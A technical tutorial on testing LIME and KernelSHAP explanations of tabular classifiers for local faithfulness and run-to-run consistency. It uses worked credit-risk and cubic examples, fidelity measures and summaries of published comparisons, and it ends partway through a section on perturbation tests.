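# How to test local explanations of tabular classifiers for faithfulness and run-to-run consistency

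## What a local explanation claims and what can be tested

A tabular classifier takes a row of named features, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history, and returns a score for a class, usually an estimated probability. If the class is "will default", a score of 0.9 means an estimated 90% risk of default, and a bank may refuse every loan that scores above some cut-off. Many of these classifiers are large ensembles of decision trees or neural networks. A person can inspect every parameter of such a model and still not see why one applicant scored 0.9 and another 0.2.

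Local explanation methods address that question one row at a time. They give each feature a number, called its attribution, for how far the feature raised or lowered that row's score. The best known are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both are post-hoc, meaning that the explanation comes after the model's training, and local, meaning that it concerns one specific example (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP pass rows to the classifier and record the scores, without using its internals. An explainer is the whole procedure, including its settings, that turns a classifier and a row into attributions, so two copies of LIME with different sample sizes are two explainers. The scale of the score is also a setting. The SHAP library can explain a probability or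 its log-odds, and the attributions differ between the two, so a test has to use the same scale as the explanation.

An attribution describes the classifier, even when the classifier's predictions are wrong. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, presumably because asthmatic patients got the quickest treatment. A negative attribution for asthma would describe that model accurately, but a doctor who judged explanations by medical plausibility would reject it. The relevant tests therefore compare attributions with the classifier's own scores or with other attributions, rather than with expert opinion.

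### LIME step by step

A classifier too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be close to linear around one row. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, build LIME on that hope. They fit a simple model, the surrogate, to imitate the classifier near the instance $x$. From a family $G$ of simple models, LIME picks the one that solves

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

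Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for an artificial row $z$, and $g(z')$ is the surrogate's prediction from a simplified version of that row. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated surrogates, for instance those that use many features. Garreau and von Luxburg set out what the default code does with a table of continuous features, and the documentation of the LIME library gives the settings:

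1. Cut each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. Draw 5,000 artificial rows. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random, then draw a value inside it from a normal curve truncated to the bin.
3. Recode each row as 1s and 0s, with a 1 where the feature landed in the same bin as the instance.
4. Query the classifier for the score of every artificial row.
5. Weight each row by $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ counts the features that landed in a different bin from the instance. The kernel width $\nu$ defaults to $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features.
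6. Fit a weighted linear regression of the scores on the 1s and 0s, with a mild penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression), and report up to ten coefficients as the attributions.

The neighbourhood this produces is wider than the word "local" suggests. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the sampled rows as closer to a global than a local neighbourhood and adds that the distance weights counterbalance this. With the default width, they do so only slightly. A row that shares no bin with the instance has $k=d$, and its weight is $\exp(-1/1.125)\approx 0.41$ of the maximum, however many features the table has.

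Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that, as the number of artificial rows grows, the coefficients settle on a fixed vector. That limit is the explainer's target value, the attribution it would return with unlimited sampling under its stated settings. For a very wide kernel and four bins, the target value of feature $j$ is

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the instance's bin}]-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr),$$

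with both averages over the artificial rows. So an attribution of 0.12 for "income in the second quartile" would mean that artificial applicants in that income band score 0.09 higher on average than artificial applicants in general. This is some distance from "a little more income would change this applicant's score by so much". *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) makes the same point about the binning, which breaks the obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the classifier's gradient.

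### KernelSHAP step by step

SHAP is based on the game theory problem of how to divide a payout that several players earn together. In Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution, players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's score as the payout.

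A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep the instance's values while the explainer replaces all the others. Most classifiers cannot score a row with holes in it, so every explainer of this kind needs a replacement rule for the features it treats as absent. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any classifier, takes the missing values from background data, a set of rows that usually comes from the training table. It completes the row once with each background row $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(K)}$ and averages the scores:

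$$v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\,z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ among $d$ features is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

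Twenty features already make more than a million coalitions. Lundberg and Lee's way round this is a second theorem: a weighted linear regression of $v(S)$ on the 0/1 membership of each feature returns exactly the Shapley values, provided coalition $S$ gets the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} .$$

Kernel SHAP has the same structure as LIME but uses different weights and no penalty term. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the intercept to equal the average score on the background data and the attributions to add up to the difference between the instance's score and that average.

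KernelSHAP forms coalitions of features, fills in the absent features from the background data, averages the classifier's scores and solves the regression. According to the SHAP documentation, it uses $2d+2048$ coalitions by default, where $d$ is the number of features. That is enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 features, and beyond that KernelSHAP uses a sample. Since version 0.47, the library has kept only ten features by default. An explanation for a table with thirty columns therefore has at least twenty attributions of zero, and a user could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier ignores those features.

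### One score, two sets of attributions

Take a classifier for credit risk with three features, each on a scale from 0 (good) to 1 (bad): missed payments $a$, debt $b$ and unsteadiness of income $c$. Its score is

$$f=0.1+0.3a+0.2b+0.3bc .$$

Unsteady income adds no risk by itself, but it makes debt riskier. We compare the applicant at $(1,1,1)$, who scores 0.9, with an applicant at $(0,0,0)$, who scores 0.1. The replacement rule sets an absent feature to 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this the single-reference value function, which is equivalent to using background data with one row.

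| Features kept at 1 | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Feature $c$ adds nothing when it joins before $b$ and 0.3 when it joins after. Each case occurs in half of the six orders, so $\phi_c=0.15$. Feature $b$ adds 0.2 when it joins before $c$ and 0.5 when it joins after, which averages to 0.35. Feature $a$ adds 0.3 in every order. The Shapley values are (0.30, 0.35, 0.15), and they sum to 0.8, the gap between the two applicants.

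KernelSHAP's regression gives the same result. With three features, the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones each have weight 1/3. Because the attributions must sum to 0.8, the regression fits each one to two equally weighted targets: the gain from adding the feature to the baseline and the loss from removing it from the instance. For $b$ these targets are 0.2 and 0.5, and the least-squares solution is their midpoint, 0.35.

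At the applicant's feature values, the slopes of the score are 0.3 for $a$, $0.2+0.3c=0.5$ for $b$ and $0.3b=0.3$ for $c$. Setting one feature to 0 and leaving the others at 1 lowers the score by the same amounts, because $f$ is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed.

| | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Local slopes, equal to single-feature removal effects | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

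Both rows are correct. The Shapley values divide the 0.8 difference between this applicant and the baseline among the features, splitting the joint effect of debt and unsteady income equally. The removal effects show what would happen if one thing changed. They count the joint effect of 0.3 under both $b$ and $c$, so they add up to more than 0.8. An applicant who read the 0.35 as the benefit of clearing the debt would underestimate that benefit by 0.15.

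LIME's attributions fall between the slopes and the Shapley values, and the kernel width determines which they are closer to. Suppose LIME's artificial rows contain only 0s and 1s, equally often, and ignore the small ridge penalty. The target values are then $(0.3,\;0.2+0.3q,\;0.3q)$, where $q=1/(1+e^{-1/2\nu^2})$ is the weighted share of rows in which a feature keeps its value of 1. These values approach the slopes as the kernel narrows and $q$ approaches 1, and they approach the Shapley values as the kernel widens and $q$ approaches 1/2. The match with the Shapley values depends on the score having no interaction among three or more features. The default width for three features, which many users never change, gives $q\approx 0.57$ and attributions of about (0.30, 0.37, 0.17), which are closer to the Shapley values.

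Shapley values also depend on what the classifier does far from the instance. Suppose the score were 0.4 at $(0,0,0)$ and right next to it, and unchanged elsewhere. The slopes and removal effects at $(1,1,1)$ would not change, but the Shapley values would drop to (0.20, 0.25, 0.05). *VARSHAP* (2025) cites a formal result for piecewise linear models showing that two models can behave identically around an instance and still receive arbitrarily different SHAP attributions. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the user wanted a comparison with the baseline.

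Fitted models have interactions like this too. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a random forest on the Titanic passenger list and explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 0.964 chance of survival. They used Break Down, a method that adds the features in one chosen order. When class came before age, second class lowered the boy's chance by 0.07 and his age raised it by 0.81, but when age came first, his age raised it by 0.27 and second class raised it by 0.48. The order mattered because, in this model, being a small child helped much more in second class than in third, and a single number for class can't represent that interaction.

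### Faithfulness and consistency

Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it corresponds to how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance. This definition is sound, but testing it also requires specifying what counts as behaviour and how far the vicinity reaches. The example above has two descriptions of the classifier's behaviour around the instance. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions mean something only relative to the choices behind them, such as the reference point and the perturbed rows, and that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed. That seems right, but an attribution can still be wrong once the question is fixed, when (0.30, 0.35, 0.15) is the correct division of the 0.8 and (0.30, 0.15, 0.35) is not.

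Cross-run consistency is agreement between explanations when the classifier, the instance and the settings stay the same and only the random draws differ. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, call this property stability. They warn that users often miss the problem because they call LIME once, find the result reasonable and stop. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give an example from the German Credit data in which a classifier refused a loan with high confidence. One SHAP run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run, with the same model and applicant, replaced all three with savings, checking account and credit history.

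Either property can hold without the other. Consider an explainer that always adds the features of the credit example in the order $a$, $b$, $c$. Every run returns (0.30, 0.20, 0.30), so it is perfectly consistent, but the numbers for $b$ and $c$ are wrong as Shapley values, and the number for $b$ is also wrong as a removal effect. Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when they condensed the background data into a few cluster centres, a common way to save computing time. Reruns then agreed much better. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data by more than a chance-based threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly drawn background rows. The cluster centres define a different target value, which the explainer may have estimated well, but a user who wanted attributions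 relative to the real population of borrowers did not get them.

The opposite case arises when the explainer draws a new random order on every run. Half the runs then return (0.30, 0.20, 0.30) and half return (0.30, 0.50, 0.00). Their average is exactly the Shapley vector, but no single run produces it. The explainer would have to average 225 orders to get the standard error for $c$ down to 0.01. Real estimators have a milder version of this tradeoff between bias and variance. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) derives a provably unbiased variant of KernelSHAP but finds that the original has almost no bias and much lower variance, which makes the original the better choice for someone who will see only one run.

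### Properties that are easy to confuse with consistency

An explanation can also change because something other than the random draws has changed.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-run consistency | Random draws | Classifier, instance, settings |
| Input stability | The instance, slightly | Classifier, settings |
| Disagreement between explainers | Method or settings | Classifier, instance |
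| Differences after retraining | The trained classifier | Training data, instance, explainer |

Input stability means that a small change to the instance changes the explanation only a little. It is not always desirable, because a classifier can behave differently on either side of a threshold, and a faithful explanation then has to change too. A lack of cross-run consistency cannot be justified this way, because the classifier and the instance are the same in every run.

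Explainers often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that, across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, like the difference between the two rows of attributions in the credit example, and some may come from simple mishandling. For the boy on the Titanic, Gosiewska and Biecek's table gives LIME attributions of −0.16 for age, 0.41 for sex and −0.03 for class, while the SHAP attributions are 0.41, −0.09 and 0.24. All three signs are reversed. Gosiewska and Biecek explain this by interactions, but the same pattern would appear if one explainer had scored survival and the other death, so it is worth checking which class each explainer scored before interpreting a sign. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that two methods can also agree without either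 being faithful, as they would if they shared an unsuitable replacement rule.

Retraining is the easiest of these to confuse with rerunning the explainer, because one script often does both. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can rely on different features, in which case their explanations should differ. Hwang and colleagues separate the effects by using separate random seeds for training and for the explainer's background sampling, and varying one at a time. A test of run-to-run consistency must at least keep the classifier fixed by training it once, saving it, and rerunning only the explainer.

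The literature uses "consistency" in several senses. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, use it for agreement across repeated evaluations and use "continuity" for input stability. In their review of 362 publications, they sorted measures into 41 groups, of which 18 directly address faithfulness and only two address consistency. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) uses "consistency" more broadly, to include the requirement that two models with identical outputs receive identical explanations. Lundberg and Lee's "consistency" is an axiom that compares two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in the second. Exact Shapley values provably satisfy this axiom, but repeated KernelSHAP runs, each using a small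 random sample of background rows, can still rank different features first.

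## Measuring how well a surrogate fits the classifier near the instance

LIME's attributions are the coefficients of a surrogate model, which makes its own predictions. A direct test of local faithfulness is therefore to draw points near the instance, score them with both the classifier and the surrogate, and measure the difference between the scores.

### The test and its three scores

1. Take the surrogate $g$ exactly as the explainer returned it, including the intercept.
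2. Choose a neighbourhood, meaning a distribution of artificial rows around the instance, and draw fresh rows $z_1,\dots,z_m$ from it.
3. Recode the rows in the form the surrogate expects. For default LIME, these are the 1s and 0s that mark shared bins.
4. Compute $f(z_i)$ and $g(z_i)$ for every row and summarise the gaps.

There are three common summaries. With weights $w_i$, a weighted mean classifier score $\bar f$ and a cut-off $t$ between the classes, they are

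$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f(z_i)-g(z_i))^2}{\sum_i w_i}},\qquad R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f(z_i)-g(z_i))^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(f(z_i)-\bar f)^2},$$

$$\text{label agreement}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1\{f(z_i)\ge t \text{ exactly when } g(z_i)\ge t\}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights are all 1 if the rows already cluster around the instance. If the rows come from the whole table, the weights come from a kernel like LIME's.

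The root mean squared error (RMSE) is in the units of the score, so if the score is a probability, an RMSE of 0.05 is an error of about five percentage points. RMSE is small wherever the classifier's score hardly varies, even if every attribution is wrong. $R^2$ corrects for this by dividing the squared error by the variance of the classifier's score. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, 0 means the surrogate does no better than the best constant prediction, and a negative value means it does worse. $R^2$ is undefined where the score is constant, so it makes sense to report both.

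The surrogate should be scored on rows that were not used to fit it, because a regression partly fits the noise in its own sample. Even if the classifier's scores were pure noise, a linear fit with $d$ features and $n$ rows would have an expected $R^2$ of $d/(n-1)$ on those rows. With LIME's 5,000 rows and ten features, that is 0.002, which is negligible. But a narrow kernel can leave only 30 rows with meaningful weight, and with twenty features the same formula then gives 0.69. The LIME library returns an $R^2$ with each explanation, but computes it on the rows used for the fit. *SymTorch* (2026), a comparison of LIME with surrogates built from fitted formulas, avoids the problem on its regression datasets by scoring each surrogate on held-out points from the same neighbourhood.

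### When label agreement is trivial

Label agreement is the weakest of the three, though it is easy to explain to a non-specialist. Suppose each feature varies evenly between 0.8 and 1, near the applicant at $(1,1,1)$. The credit classifier from earlier, $f=0.1+0.3a+0.2b+0.3bc$, scores at least 0.69 in that region, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the bank refuses everyone there. The surrogate $g=0.9+0.3(1-a)+0.5(1-b)+0.3(1-c)$ reverses the direction of every feature's effect, so that fewer missed payments and less debt make default more likely. It also refuses everyone in the region, so its label agreement is 100%, even though its $R^2$ is about −40.

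The same thing happens wherever one class fills the neighbourhood, which is usual for a confident prediction. A report of label agreement therefore needs to include the share of neighbourhood rows in the larger class, because a surrogate that always predicts that class would score that much.

Some evaluations check only whether the surrogate gives the classifier's label at the instance itself. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (Ranjbar and Safabakhsh, 2022) did this for 1,000 test rows of Adult, a census table used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Its linear surrogate matched the classifier's label for 79.4% of the rows. Most people in the table earn less than the threshold, so a surrogate that always predicted the lower class might have done as well. Accuracy figures for a random forest on the same data, reported in *When Feature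 Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), imply that the forest predicts the lower class for about 82% of test rows. The comparison is rough because Ranjbar and Safabakhsh explained a neural network.

### The neighbourhood decides the score

Suppose that a classifier has one feature and that its score, on a log-odds scale, is $f(x)=x^3-x$. The instance is at $x=0$, where the true slope is $-1$, so a small increase in the feature lowers the score. Fit a straight line with Gaussian weights of width $h$. The moments of the normal distribution give everything in closed form:

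$$\text{slope}=\frac{E[x f(x)]}{E[x^2]}=\frac{3h^4-h^2}{h^2}=3h^2-1,\qquad R^2=\frac{(3h^2-1)^2}{15h^4-6h^2+1},\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt6\,h^3 .$$

| Width $h$ | Fitted slope | $R^2$ | RMSE | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 100% |
| 0.3 | −0.73 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 95% |
| 1 | +2 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 32% |
| 2 | +11 | 0.56 | 19.6 | 62% |

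At $h=0.3$, the surrogate understates the slope by about a quarter but has the right sign and fits well. At $h=0.5$, it understates the slope by three quarters, although label agreement is still 95%. At $h=2$, its slope is +11, which has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of a small change. Its $R^2$ there is 0.56, a moderate fit that many users would accept, and it is a reasonable summary of the wide region, where the cubic term dominates.

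$R^2$ does not fall steadily as the neighbourhood widens, either. It drops to zero at $h=0.58$, where the fitted line is flat, and then climbs towards 0.6. For another function, one that rises steadily with a feature except for a narrow dip at the instance, a wide fit can have an $R^2$ close to 1 and a slope with the wrong sign. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) treats high fidelity on perturbed samples as evidence that the explanation describes local behaviour reliably. That inference holds only if the samples cover the region the user cares about.

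Scoring the surrogate on a neighbourhood chosen separately from the one used for fitting is a good way to catch the problem. The line fitted at $h=2$ has an $R^2$ of about −236 when tested on points from a neighbourhood of width 0.3.

### What default LIME estimates

The effect of kernel width on real LIME explanations is harder to see, because the bins come in between. The target value given earlier assumes a very wide kernel, but Garreau and von Luxburg also derived it for any width. With $p$ bins per feature, kernel width $\nu$ and $c=\frac1p+\bigl(1-\frac1p\bigr)e^{-1/2\nu^2}$, the coefficient of feature $j$ tends to

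$$\beta_j=\frac{pc}{pc-1}\Bigl(E_\pi[f\mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the instance's bin}]-E_\pi[f]\Bigr),$$

where $E_\pi$ is an average over the artificial rows with the kernel weights. The rows in the instance's bin have a weighted share of $1/(pc)$, so the formula simplifies to the weighted average score of rows that share the bin minus that of rows that do not. The proof assumes a bounded score and no ridge penalty, but their experiments showed that the default penalty makes no visible difference at ordinary widths.

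The default width of $0.75\sqrt d$ comes close to a very wide kernel: with ten features, it raises the share of rows in the instance's bin only from 25% to 26.7%. A typical row, after weighting, matches the instance in fewer than three features out of ten. (Garreau and von Luxburg write the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which would make the share 26.3%.)

Binning also affects the fidelity test, because every row in the same bins as the instance gets the same code and the surrogate therefore predicts one number for all of them. A neighbourhood small enough to stay inside those bins gives an $R^2$ of zero or less for any classifier. Garreau and von Luxburg similarly conclude that the surrogate cannot match the classifier's score at every point within a given set of bins. Turning the binning off, as Patel did, is better when LIME's coefficients are meant to describe small changes.

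The sign of a coefficient can also depend on the kernel width. With a narrow kernel, the two averages come mostly from rows that resemble the instance in other respects, and with a wide one they come from all rows. If a feature raises the score among the similar rows but lowers it across all rows, its coefficient changes sign at some width in between. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this with a kernel regression model on a table of wine measurements, where the third feature's coefficient switched sign as the width varied. They averaged over 100 runs at each width, so the switch was not due to sampling noise.

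For a linear model, the sign problem disappears, and the default coefficients depend on the bins but not on the width. In one experiment with a linear model of ten features, evenly spread training data and an instance near the centre, changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero. With five bins, the average value in the middle bin equals the average of the other four, so the difference cancels. *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis that used ordinary distances for the weights, found that changing the width alone could produce the same effect. For the model $10x_1-10x_2$, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, while a width of 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation.

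Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and find the default satisfactory, because coefficients shrink to zero at very small widths and are erratic at intermediate ones. This is sensible advice for getting stable coefficients, but at large widths they describe broad averages, and a user who reads them as local slopes will sometimes get the sign wrong.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

LIME has long been criticized for not being very local. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points and plotted the class boundaries implied by LIME's surrogates for three instances in different places. These boundaries had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near each instance. After fitting the surrogates, they measured fidelity on points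 drawn uniformly from a ball around the instance. Fidelity was significantly worse in small balls than in large ones, although a local method should do better in small ones.

Laugel and colleagues' remedy, Local Surrogate, searches outwards from the instance for the nearest point that the classifier puts in the other class. It then draws rows evenly around that point, so that both classes appear, and fits the surrogate to them. Laugel and colleagues scored the methods on rows inside balls with a radius of 5% of the distance to the furthest row. Their measure was AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random row from one class above a random row from the other.

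| Data | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the kernel width helped little on the four real tables, which suggests that reweighting a global sample isn't enough. The results are from 2018 and cover only random forests. AUC is undefined in a ball that contains only one class, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a ball can be too small to reach the boundary. More fundamentally, for an applicant with a score of 0.9, Local Surrogate describes what matters near the closest applicant whom the bank would accept, who may be a long way off, rather than what matters near the original applicant.

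In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) examined why narrowing LIME's kernel fails. On a wine dataset with binning off, a width of 0.1 gave a surrogate with all coefficients at zero, because nearly all the weight fell on the instance itself. Default LIME also draws few rows near the instance. A random row shares each of the instance's bins with probability 1/4, so out of 5,000 rows with ten features, only about 18 match the instance in seven or more, and a complete match occurs about once in 200 explanations. The ridge penalty makes the problem worse. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) point out that when all the weights are tiny, the penalty dominates the fitting error and pulls the coefficients towards zero. They also argue that the penalty has no purpose here, since the classifier's scores contain no noise.

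S-LIME draws its rows at the chosen scale in the first place, from a normal distribution of width $\sigma$ around the instance, and gives them equal weight. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the coefficients tend to the classifier's gradient, provided it has one. Gaudel and colleagues report the average $R^2$ at the best width for each method:

| Data and classifier | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.99 | 1.00 |
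| Diabetes, neural network | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Compas, logistic regression | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Compas, neural network | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Compas, random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The scores near 1 are weaker evidence than they seem, because any smooth function is almost linear in a small enough region. A method that is allowed to shrink its neighbourhood can therefore bring $R^2$ arbitrarily close to 1, as the first row of the cubic table shows. A better test is whether the explanation recovers the features the classifier uses. These were known for the logistic regression on Compas, a table of criminal defendants, and S-LIME recovered an average of 100% of them, compared with 52% for LIME.

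A random forest's score is constant between splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a very local surrogate usually shows no feature effects. Gaudel and colleagues suggest a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based explanation for such models. *Regional Explanations* (2026) questions whether a linear approximation has a clear meaning at all where the classifier jumps, which is common in tables with categorical features. Boosted trees have the same steps, so for both kinds of model the tester has to choose a neighbourhood wide enough to cross several splits and report its width.

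OptiLIME treats the choice of kernel width as a trade-off between fit and stability. A narrow kernel usually fits better, but it leaves fewer effective rows, so the coefficients vary more between runs. The user sets a target $R^2$, and the method searches for the widest kernel that meets it, which should also be the most stable. Visani and colleagues set the target at 0.9 for a boosted-tree model of mortality risk, trained on 79 clinical features from 14,407 people, and explained its predictions for two of those people. One more year of age raised the risk score by 3.56 for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The younger person needed a narrower kernel and got a less stable explanation. Each search took two to two and a half minutes on a laptop.

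The method relies on $R^2$ falling steadily as the kernel widens, which Visani and colleagues confirmed on a one-feature toy problem. This assumption fails for the cubic. A target $R^2$ of 0.9 leads to a width of 0.31 and an acceptable slope of −0.71. But two widths give an $R^2$ of exactly 0.5: 0.43, with a slope of −0.45, and 1.35, with a slope of +4.4. Taking the wider one, as the method does, gives a slope with the wrong sign. A high target avoids this error in the example, but not in general.

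The right neighbourhood depends on what the user wants to know, so none of these procedures can determine it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that feature-importance methods sometimes leave the region unspecified, so readers can't tell which other cases the explanation applies to. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) proposes looking at several levels of locality instead of searching for one correct level. A practical approach is to define a region in the table's units before fitting any surrogate, for instance income within 10% and debt within $2,000 of the applicant's, and to report the coefficients and $R^2$ for that region and for a few wider and narrower ones. The results shown to the user should include any change in a coefficient's sign between regions.

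### Reading reported fidelity scores

Published figures vary widely, largely because methods sample different neighbourhoods. *ABLE* (2025) reports an $R^2$ of 0.946 for LIME on Adult with a neural network, and between 0.456 and 0.945 for three LIME variants. It uses separate evaluation points, as it should, but draws them from each method's own neighbourhood. The figures therefore show how well each surrogate fits the classifier in its own neighbourhood. They can't rank the methods, because a method that samples a region where the classifier is simple will score higher.

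*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) instead tested every method on the same points, 50,000 for each instance at each of six widths. It compared LIME with LEMON, which samples from a ball around the instance, and with the paper's own method, HF-LIME, which samples the same way but fits a piecewise linear surrogate. For a naive Bayes classifier on a wine dataset, LIME's RMSE was 0.009 at a width of 0.1, 0.652 at LIME's default width and 0.848 at a width of 4. Since the classifier's scores are probabilities, a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an RMSE of at most 0.5. LIME did worse than that at its default width and at a width of 4, probably because it samples from the distribution of the training data, and weights can narrow that sample but not widen it. At a width of 4, the test points lie well outside the sample, and a linear surrogate's predictions there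 fall below 0 or rise above 1. LEMON and HF-LIME, which trained on the same distribution as the test points, had RMSEs of 0.282 and 0.226.

Some of HF-LIME's average 65% reduction in error relative to LIME therefore comes from the match between training and test points. The comparison with LEMON is fairer because both methods sample in the same way, and HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's. The drawback is that HF-LIME's surrogate is nonlinear, so it no longer has a single slope for each feature.

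A fidelity score can also stay the same while the explanation changes. Patel froze a random forest on Adult and rounded the age column to a few values before passing it to the forest. In two of the six conditions, LIME's attribution for age moved by more than reruns alone would produce, yet the surrogate's $R^2$ was essentially constant. The coefficient of one feature among twelve can change without much effect on the overall fit, so $R^2$ is weak evidence about any single attribution.

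### Why SHAP's exact sum is no evidence of local fit

KernelSHAP's weights force the SHAP values to add up exactly to the required total for every classifier and every instance, so an exact sum doesn't show that the surrogate fits well. In the credit example, the vector (0.80, 0, 0) also adds up to the required 0.8, even though it assigns debt no contribution.

The cubic shows how the two properties differ. If we explain $x=0$ against a baseline of $x=2$, where the score is 6, the single feature's Shapley value is $f(0)-f(2)=-6$, and the sum is exact. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, turn SHAP values into a linear model by dividing each one by the feature's distance from the baseline, which here gives a slope of $-6/(-2)=+3$. The line passes through the classifier's score at the instance, but the true slope there is −1, and on points sampled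 around the instance with width 0.3 the line's $R^2$ is about −23.

Amparore and colleagues distinguish the two ideas in their evaluation toolkit, LEAF. "Local fidelity" is agreement on labels across a neighbourhood, measured by the F1 score, and "local concordance" is $\max(0,\,1-|f(x)-g(x)|)$ at the instance alone. They point out that SHAP guarantees perfect concordance only when the explanation keeps every feature. If a user keeps only the largest few, their values need not add up. Checking the sum is still a useful software test, because a failure can reveal that someone has mixed up probabilities and log-odds or explained the wrong class.

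They also warn that a neighbourhood score favours LIME and similar methods, because these fit their surrogates to minimise almost the same error that the score measures. A low $R^2$ for a line built from SHAP values shows that the values poorly predict the effect of small changes near the instance, but SHAP may still have calculated them correctly.

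## Changing features and watching the prediction

If a feature matters to a prediction, replacing its value should change the classifier's score. Perturbation tests replace the values of one or more features, query the classifier again and compare the change in score with the attributions. They need only the classifier's scores and one number per feature, so the same test works for any attribution method, including LIME and SHAP.

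Let $R$ be a set of features to remove and $x_{\setminus R}$ the instance with replacement values in those features. The drop in the score is

$$\Delta(R)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}).$$

$f$ is the score of the class being explained, and that class must stay the same even if the model would assign the altered row to another. In the credit example, the class is "default". Every test depends on the replacement value, which is 0 in this example. The table shows the drop in $f$ for every set of features, next to the sums of the two earlier attribution vectors.

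| Features removed | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Sum of local slopes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

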